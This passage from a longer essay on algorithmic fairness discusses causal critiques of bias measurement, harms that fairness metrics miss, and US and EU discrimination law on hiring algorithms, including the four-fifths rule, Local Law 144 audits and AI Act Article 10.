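In the 1970s, Berkeley's graduate programs accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the gap vanished within departments. The overall gap arose because women applied more often to departments with few places per applicant. A standard causal analysis separates the direct effect of sex on admission from its indirect effect through the choice of department, and counts only the direct effect as intentional discrimination. This analysis assumes modularity, which means that one causal path could change while the others stayed the same.

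Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject the assumption because they think patterns such as men's dominance of mathematics are part of what sex means as a social category. They compare sex with Catholicism. Belief in the resurrection of Christ helps make Catholicism what it is, so an analyst cannot treat the belief as an effect of being Catholic and remove it while leaving Catholicism otherwise the same. If Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right, the effect of sex "on its own" has no clear meaning, and an analysis that sets aside the choice of department also sets aside part of what makes sex discrimination a serious wrong.

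This objection mostly doesn't apply to the equation above, because $D$ is a difference between averages and requires only a way of sorting people into groups. Experiments with fictitious résumés are also still informative if interpreted modestly. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that a researcher could tell a decision-maker that a particular Catholic doesn't believe in papal infallibility, and observe what happens. Similarly, an employer who responds differently when only the age on a résumé changes has treated two applications unequally, whatever kind of thing age is.

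Judea Pearl, who developed much of modern causal analysis, answers critics of modularity more broadly by arguing that analysts can reason about an intervention even if nobody could carry it out. This addresses the worry that changing only someone's sex is impossible in practice, but not the critics' objection that the change has no definite meaning. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann suggest that researchers first set out which practices and beliefs make up a social category, and then debate which ways of acting on them are wrong. An auditor at Berkeley who found a zero direct effect would then still have to ask whether it was fair for the university to offer so few places in the subjects that women chose.

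### Harms outside the measured gap

A fairness audit usually compares the outputs of a single system. Anna Lauren Hoffmann, whose criticism Green summarises, objects that research of this kind concentrates on bad actors, on one form of disadvantage at a time and on a narrow set of goods. Andrew Selbst and colleagues call a related mistake the framing trap. As Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, explains it, researchers set aside the organisation that uses an algorithm, and the society around it, in order to get a clean technical problem. (Narayanan is a co-author of *Fairness and Machine Learning*, and describes writing it as a long exercise in disillusionment.)

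Kuhlman, Jackson and Chunara (2020) point out in *No computation without representation* that clinics can treat equal shares of patients from every group while unequal access to care still affects who gets better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that clinics treat 80% of their patients in both groups, but 90% of sick people in one group reach a clinic and only 50% in the other. An audit of the clinics would show no gap in treatment rates, even though 72% of all sick people in the first group get treatment, compared with 40% in the second.

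Narayanan's example is hiring, where employers use automated video interviews and personality games mostly for poorly paid jobs, such as retail and call-centre work, and rarely to hire the engineers and psychologists who build these tools. Narayanan considers having to perform for a machine demeaning, and this burden falls mainly on people with low incomes. Comparing pass rates within one tool can't reveal this burden.

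Kasy and Abebe ask who gets to choose what an algorithm maximises. They suggest measuring power by inferring from a rule's decisions how much weight it implicitly gives to each person's gains. Suppose a training place costs 1,000. An agency gives one to Ann, who will gain 500 from it, and refuses Ben, who would gain 2,000. This makes sense only if the agency counts each unit of Ann's gain as worth more than 1,000/500 = 2, and each unit of Ben's as worth less than 1,000/2,000 = 0.5. The rule therefore gives Ann's gains more than four times the weight of Ben's.

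This calculation is also a partial reply, because it shows that researchers can measure much of what fairness metrics leave out. In Kasy and Abebe's procedure, an auditor chooses an outcome that matters to the people affected, such as income or days in jail, picks a measure of inequality, estimates how each decision changes the outcome, and compares the rules. The estimates are trustworthy only if decisions varied for reasons unrelated to anything missing from the records, as in an experiment. Even a perfect set of implied values wouldn't show whether the agency had the right to choose between Ann and Ben in this way.

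### An accurate tool for a harmful purpose

Powles and Nissenbaum, in *The Seductive Diversion of 'Solving' Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), argue that the search for unbiased systems draws attention away from whether anyone should build them. Their example is face recognition that works poorly on women of colour, partly because the training data contain too few of them. Developers can add more photographs, but Powles and Nissenbaum warn that this can have perverse consequences. If a government uses the system to identify people at protests, for example, making it equally accurate for women of colour lets the government identify more of them. Powles and Nissenbaum want publicly accountable outside bodies that can stop the use of systems that do too much social harm.

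Every term in the gap equation could be zero for such a system, and the objection would be just as strong, because the equation measures only differences between groups, not harm that falls on all of them equally.

Stinson traces the bias in some projects to the choice of problem. In 2016, two researchers trained a classifier to recognise criminals from their faces, using photographs of convicts and of people they presumed innocent. Stinson argues that a more balanced set of photographs would not have helped much, because the researchers took the perspective of the police and ignored evidence that criminal justice systems often discriminate in deciding whom to suspect, charge and convict.

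Narayanan applies the same test to COMPAS by asking whether its use would be just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Jailing people before trial because of what they might do is itself controversial. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked survey respondents to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. They concluded from the answers that even a short detention is so harmful that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it, and that no existing tool can identify people who pose such a risk. Other methods of comparing liberty with safety might give a different answer, but if Stevenson and Mayson are right, equalizing the false positive rates would only distribute an unjustified harm more evenly.

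The usual reply is that refusing to build a tool leaves the decision to people, who may be worse. In one experiment that Kleinberg and colleagues cite, American employers called back 34% of white applicants and 14% of equivalent Black ones. They also discuss reports that Amazon had abandoned a recruiting tool because it favoured men. If the tool had learned this from the firm's past hiring, going back to human hiring would bring back the source of the bias. Amsterdam had the same problem when it returned to caseworkers it had found to be biased. The reply is good when somebody has to make the decision anyway, as in hiring. It is much weaker for identifying protesters or guessing criminality from faces, because a government doesn't have to do either.

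### The case for measuring

The best argument for measuring statistical bias is that it shows where to act. In the invented example, the employer can remove 3 points by replacing managers' ratings with a better measure of performance, and 1 point by asking for grades. Without the breakdown, it would know only that the scores differ by 8 points, and might try to fix the training procedure, which was already narrowing the gap.

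An algorithm's decisions are also easier to examine than a person's. Recruiters spend about six seconds on each résumé, according to a study that Kleinberg and colleagues cite, and may not know why they rejected someone. An auditor with access to a model can change one entry on an application and see whether the score changes. If the employer has kept the training data, another party can train its own model on them. If the new model is much more accurate, that suggests somebody built the original badly or tampered with it.

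Kleinberg and colleagues say this advantage depends on rules that require firms to keep such records and open them to inspection. Without safeguards, they say, discrimination could become even harder to detect. The condition is often not met. In Barcelona, for example, the employment agency did not know how its own software ranked candidates.

They also show that understanding the source of a gap can lead to a better remedy than hiding group differences from the model. Using American survey data on 4,274 white and 469 Black students who had attended four-year colleges, they simulated admitting the half with the best predicted grades. They then varied the share of Black students and compared three models at the point where 14% of those admitted would go on to get low grades:

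| Model | Black share of admitted students |
|---|---|
| Does not use race | 7% |
| Inputs adjusted to have equal averages for both races | 11% |
| Uses race | 19% |

The model that used race did best because test scores and school grades predicted college results differently for Black and white students. The other two models applied a single relationship to both groups, so they ranked some strong Black students among the weakest. The sample of Black students is small, and whether a college may use race in this way is a legal question. But the result is a reason not to assume that the method that removes group differences from the data most thoroughly helps the disadvantaged group most.

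Defenders can also argue that a structural gap is real information and should remain visible in the score. Green lists Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues among those who took Northpointe's side in the COMPAS dispute for a similar reason. If the risks behind the scores really are unequal, the remedy lies mostly outside the model. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish removing bias that an algorithm introduced from using the algorithm to address disadvantage in the world, and they regard both as legitimate.

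Green's own proposals are surprisingly close to this. For college admissions, he recommends giving Black and white children more equal schooling, which would shrink the gap in qualifications, and making it easier to live comfortably without a degree, which would make the gap matter less. Sometimes the better remedy is to help more people. Narayanan cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that, under certain conditions, a welfare agency does more good by spending money on extra places than on a better model for choosing who gets them.

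### Facts and values

Green agrees with Kleinberg and colleagues on more of the facts than their language suggests. Both think that groups really do differ, that unjust conditions produced many of the differences, and that an accurate model will reproduce them.

They differ more over what happens when institutions adopt these tools. The 42% reduction in New York's jail population comes from a simulation in which the model's recommendations replace the judges' decisions. When Kentucky introduced risk assessment, judges still made the decisions, and white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. According to research that Narayanan quotes, the tool was no more biased than the judges' own discretion. Judges in mostly white rural counties had relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities. Evidence of this kind could settle much of the argument about whether better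 prediction helps disadvantaged groups in practice.

Narayanan notes that many scholars assert or imply that correcting bias delays deeper reform, and that this claim is difficult to test. Companies that sell hiring tools have gained good publicity from bias audits while avoiding independent tests of whether the tools predict job performance, which fits the claim. But public pressure over bias also led British police to change a risk assessment tool that flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. Neither example shows what would have happened without the attention to bias.

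Such evidence could not settle whether a court may jail someone for a crime they have not committed, or who should bear the loss from the 6 points in the example. The employer could hire by productivity alone and leave the loss with the disadvantaged group. It could accept somewhat lower productivity and bear part of the loss itself, or taxpayers could fund better schools. In the case of Amazon's delivery areas, Narayanan argues that how far a company must make up for the country's past injustice is a question for democratic politics, and that fairness definitions cannot settle it.

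Kleinberg and colleagues also leave such choices to people, but they think an algorithm makes the choices clearer. They imagine two hiring algorithms, one of which would select a workforce that is 1% more productive but includes 10% fewer minority workers. An employer can then see exactly what it would give up by choosing either one. Green objects that this framing makes the two algorithms look like the only options, when a society could also change the conditions that make the two goals conflict.

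## Does passing a bias test satisfy discrimination law?

In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, whether through disparate treatment or disparate impact. A bias test measures something close to disparate impact, but a disparity alone does not decide a court case.

The disparate impact doctrine dates from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required workers to have a high school education or pass a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job well, and both kept out more Black than white workers. The Supreme Court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. Congress added the doctrine to the statute in 1991.

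A case that reaches trial now has three steps, which a Justice Department opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), sets out:

1. The worker shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

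Suppose a screening model recommends 50% of men and 30% of women. If its scores predict job performance well, the employer may win at the second step. But the employer can lose at the third step if the women's expert trains another model that finds good workers equally well and recommends 45% of women, and the employer refuses to switch. Demographic parity is relevant only to the first step. Watson-Daniels and colleagues searched among labels and models using hospital data, which is closer to what the third step requires.

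The first step also requires more than showing a gap. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), most of an Alaskan salmon cannery's production workers were not white, while most of its other staff were. The Supreme Court held that these totals were not enough and that the workers had to identify the practice that caused the gap. Figures for each stage of hiring, like those from Barcelona, are more useful for this than the overall share of women hired.

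### A rule of thumb

In 1978, four federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures to describe what they would generally treat as evidence of adverse impact. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues point out in *Auditing the Audits* (2025) that the rule isn't the legal standard for discrimination, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has called it "merely a rule of thumb". A practice with a selection-rate ratio of 0.6 can be lawful if the employer justifies it, while an unjustified practice can be unlawful even at 0.9 if the gap is too large to be chance.

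Under the Guidelines, a selection procedure with an adverse impact counted as discriminatory unless the employer had validated it by showing evidence that it measures or predicts how well people do the job. None of the fairness metrics can replace that evidence. For example, a model that picks applicants at random has an expected ratio of selection rates between groups of 1, but it doesn't predict how well anyone will do the job.

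### When the correction is itself discrimination

An employer that finds a gap between groups can violate discrimination law by trying to close it. New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters an exam for promotions, and white firefighters did better than the others. The city feared a disparate impact suit and threw out the results. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, because the city had no "strong basis in evidence" for thinking it would have lost such a suit. The majority added that before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity.

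That last point is probably the best legal defence of data adjustment, which takes place before anyone applies. But the 1991 amendments also forbid employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or to use different cut-offs, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Separate cut-offs for each group, the correction Narla tested, are therefore very hard to defend in hiring, as is feature repair that changes an applicant's test score based on their sex.

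The legality of reweighting is less clear. If the model is trained without the protected attribute as an input, two applicants with the same features get the same score. But the employer chose the weights by group to change how many people it selects from each group. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a neutral-looking action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, reweighting by race is unlawful, and pymetrics' practice of searching for a model that passes the four-fifths rule looks doubtful too.

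Replacing a bad label carries less legal risk. An employer that finds its managers' ratings unreliable can train the model on employees' measured output instead, without using anyone's race or sex, and its reason for the change would hold even if the gap between groups stayed the same.

### Federal enforcement since April 2025

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs federal agencies to avoid relying on disparate impact as far as they can. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that the order also directs the EEOC to dismiss lawsuits already under way. The EEOC then stopped investigating disparate impact complaints, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for programmes that receive federal money. The Federal Trade Commission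 gave up disparate impact cases in August 2026, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

The Office of Legal Counsel issued its opinion in June 2026, at the EEOC's request. It concludes that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for a disparity alone, whatever the employer probably intended, and so push employers to make decisions by race. It would keep disparate impact as a way of exposing hidden intent, with three changes:

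- An employer would need to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and courts would presume that selection procedures are job related.
- Workers would have to show from the start of a case that the practice itself, and not some outside factor, caused the disparity.
- They would need specific evidence of an available alternative that works equally well and has less impact.

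Under the first change, almost any hiring model trained to predict something an employer plausibly cares about would survive the second step of a case. Even a model trained on biased ratings would survive, unless a court found the ratings irrational.

The worry behind the opinion is reasonable. New Haven faced a possible lawsuit whichever way it decided, and the Supreme Court warned in *Wards Cove* that liability based on raw statistics alone would leave many employers with no practical option except quotas. But the law's justification step already partly addresses this worry, and the opinion weakens that step so much that few claims would be left.

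Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* summarises a reply published by former leaders of the EEOC. They argue that the Supreme Court has repeatedly treated the two halves of Title VII as compatible, and that the opinion relies heavily on Justice Scalia's concurrence in *Ricci*, which no other justice joined. They also object to the presumption that selection procedures are job related. This objection seems strong, because the statute requires the employer to "demonstrate" job-relatedness, and in 1991 Congress overrode the part of *Wards Cove* that had left the burden of persuasion with the workers. Two of the recent Supreme Court decisions that the opinion cites, *Louisiana v. Callais* and *Allen v. Milligan*, are about electoral districts rather than employment.

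The four-fifths rule may soon end. The law firm Ogletree reported that the EEOC planned to rescind the interpretive parts of the Guidelines, effective January 2027. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports that the commissioners voted 2–1 to do so on 8 December 2026. But TrustList is a small trade site, and NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026), which covers the commission's meeting that day, describes a different 2–1 vote. That vote ended the requirement for large companies to submit yearly figures on the race, ethnicity and sex of their staff.

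Andrea Lucas, who chairs the EEOC, told NPR that companies had used these figures to favour some groups when hiring and promoting, and that a decision is unlawful if race or sex motivates it even in part. The commission can still subpoena the data in an investigation. Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against, said that discrimination would be harder to prove without the figures. The figures rarely proved discrimination by themselves, but investigators often used them to decide where to look.

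Title VII still applies. According to Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026), employers will still face disparate impact liability after the Guidelines are gone, and workers can bring their own lawsuits. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California ruled in 2024 that a job applicant could pursue a disparate impact claim against a company whose software screens candidates for employers.

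An American employer therefore risks one kind of legal claim by ignoring a gap and another by correcting it. The audit can be evidence in either. Ogletree stresses that adverse-impact analysis is a statistical method, not a legal theory, and that lawyers can also use data to prove disparate treatment.

### New York City's impact ratios

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, is one of the few laws that require a particular bias statistic. An employer may use an automated hiring tool only if it has had the tool audited within the past year, published a summary of the audit and notified candidates. The audit must report an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The impact ratio is the disparate impact ratio with the group that has the highest selection rate as the reference.

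For tools that produce a score, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. Few employers interview half of their applicants, so this comparison can miss a gap in who gets interviewed. Suppose two groups of equal size have bell-shaped scores with the same spread, and one group's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. About 54% of the higher group and 46% of the lower group score above the median, a ratio of 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top 5% of all applicants, it interviews about 6% of the higher group and 4% of the lower group, and the ratio falls to 0.66.

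The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.3 complies by publishing it, although a lawyer might use the published figure in a discrimination claim.

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for these audits and found 44 reports, containing 116 audits, published up to early November 2024. The reports covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. The rest did not necessarily break the law, because employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether it applies to their tools.

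Most of the individual ratios were above 0.8, but 53% of the audits contained at least one below it. None of the low ratios came from comparisons by sex alone. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, and many reports therefore gave no ratio for Native American or Pacific Islander applicants.

The data behind the ratios were often poor. Three quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, but the law lets auditors pool records from many employers, so an employer can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Another 16% used "test data", which the law allows when there are too few real records. Two audits could not measure how the tool treats people, because one scored invented applicants with a random number generator and the other used data in which every group had the same selection rate.

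Missing information about race and sex was an even more common problem, affecting 83% of the audits. To see how much it could matter, let $a_{\text{app}}$ be the known applicants from a group, $a_{\text{sel}}$ the number of them selected, and $x$ the number of applicants whose group nobody recorded. If all $x$ belonged to this group, its selection rate would lie between

$$\frac{a_{\text{sel}}}{a_{\text{app}} + x} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{a_{\text{sel}} + x}{a_{\text{app}} + x}$$

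Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex. The reported ratio for women is 0.9. If those 50 were all women, the selection rate for women could be anywhere from 30% to 63%, depending on how many of the 50 were selected, and the ratio could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.27. By this method, the true value could have been below 0.8 for 70% of the ratios in the audits.

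That is a worst case, as Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge, since the missing applicants will hardly ever all come from one group. When the researchers assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. Even so, an employer could not safely treat such an audit as proof that its tool was fair. Some companies still made such claims. One vendor wrote in a public report that its audit had ensured that no biases influenced its screening, but the report apparently didn't give the number of applicants in each group.

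Gerchick and colleagues knew of no case in which the city had enforced the law. They recommended that employers submit audits in a standard format to a public archive, because some employers had replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address.

### What the EU requires of training data

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the data as well as the results. Article 10 applies to high-risk systems, including those used for hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits. Developers must examine their data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. Under the article, this is especially important for systems whose outputs influence their future inputs, as in the predictive policing example. The data must also be sufficiently representative and,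 as far as possible, free of errors for the intended purpose.

The Act contains no formula for bias and no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. A developer could reweight its records until the base rates are equal, or leave them alone and look for errors in the labels. Either way, it would have to explain why its choice was appropriate.

Either way, the developer usually needs to know people's group membership. EU data protection law generally prohibits processing sensitive data, which includes ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation but not sex or age. Article 10 makes an exception where processing such data is strictly necessary to find and correct bias in high-risk systems, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The developer must secure the data, limit access, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the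 bias. It may not pass them to anyone else, so the exception would not have given the journalists in Amsterdam the individual records they lacked.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. In its original proposal of November 2025, the European Commission also wanted to extend the exception for sensitive data to other AI systems, and to organisations that use AI as well as those that develop it. It also proposed to relax "strictly necessary" to "necessary". An organisation that wants to rely on the exception should check the wording of the adopted text, not the proposal.

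### Metrics that preserve the record

Older EU directives prohibit discrimination whether or not a computer is involved. Indirect discrimination, the counterpart of disparate impact, occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* that these laws aim at substantive equality. Substantive equality requires the law to help change the conditions that hold some groups back, whereas formal equality requires only that everyone face the same rules.

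They then sort fairness metrics by how each treats inequality already in the data. A metric is "bias preserving" if a classifier that perfectly reproduces the recorded labels always satisfies it. Equalized odds is an example, because such a classifier makes no errors in any group. A metric is "bias transforming" if such a classifier can fail it, as with demographic parity. The employer in the earlier example hired 60% of group 1 and 20% of group 2. A classifier that copied all those decisions would satisfy equalized odds but fail demographic parity by 40 percentage points.

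Wachter and colleagues argue that using a bias-preserving metric can produce a disadvantage that counts as discrimination on its face, so the organisation has to justify it. They do not say that using such a metric is illegal. For decisions about people, they recommend bias-transforming metrics, which don't take the existing distribution of outcomes as the standard.

Wachter and colleagues' main example is the British exam algorithm of 2020, which matched grades to each school's past results. It raised grades at small private schools and lowered them at large state schools, where more of the pupils came from ethnic minorities. After protests, the government used teachers' predictions instead. They say this fixed a technical bias but left the social one in place, because unequal schooling had already affected how well pupils could do, and teachers' expectations can be biased too.

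The classification is useful because it shows what a developer accepts by choosing a metric. However, it doesn't separate wrong labels from labels that accurately record an unequal situation, which need different remedies. It also describes perfect classifiers, and real ones don't preserve a gap exactly. If the employer's classifier had a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups, it would satisfy equalized odds and approve 56% of group 1 and 32% of group 2. The classifier's mistakes alone would shrink the gap from 40 points to 24.

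A more serious objection is that a bias-transforming metric can harm the group it is meant to help. In the American hospital program, for example, enforcing demographic parity would have taken places from Black patients, who were already under-selected relative to how ill they were. A metric that does not use the labels cannot account for real differences in need, so it serves substantive equality only if someone has already worked out what each group is owed.

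EU law also limits how directly an employer may pursue equal outcomes. In *Kalanke v. Bremen* (1995), the European Court of Justice rejected a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men in jobs where women were under-represented. Two years later, in *Marschall*, it accepted a similar rule that let the employer choose the man for reasons specific to him. A classifier adjusted to select equal shares of men and women, without anyone reviewing individual cases, could be closer to the rule the court rejected.
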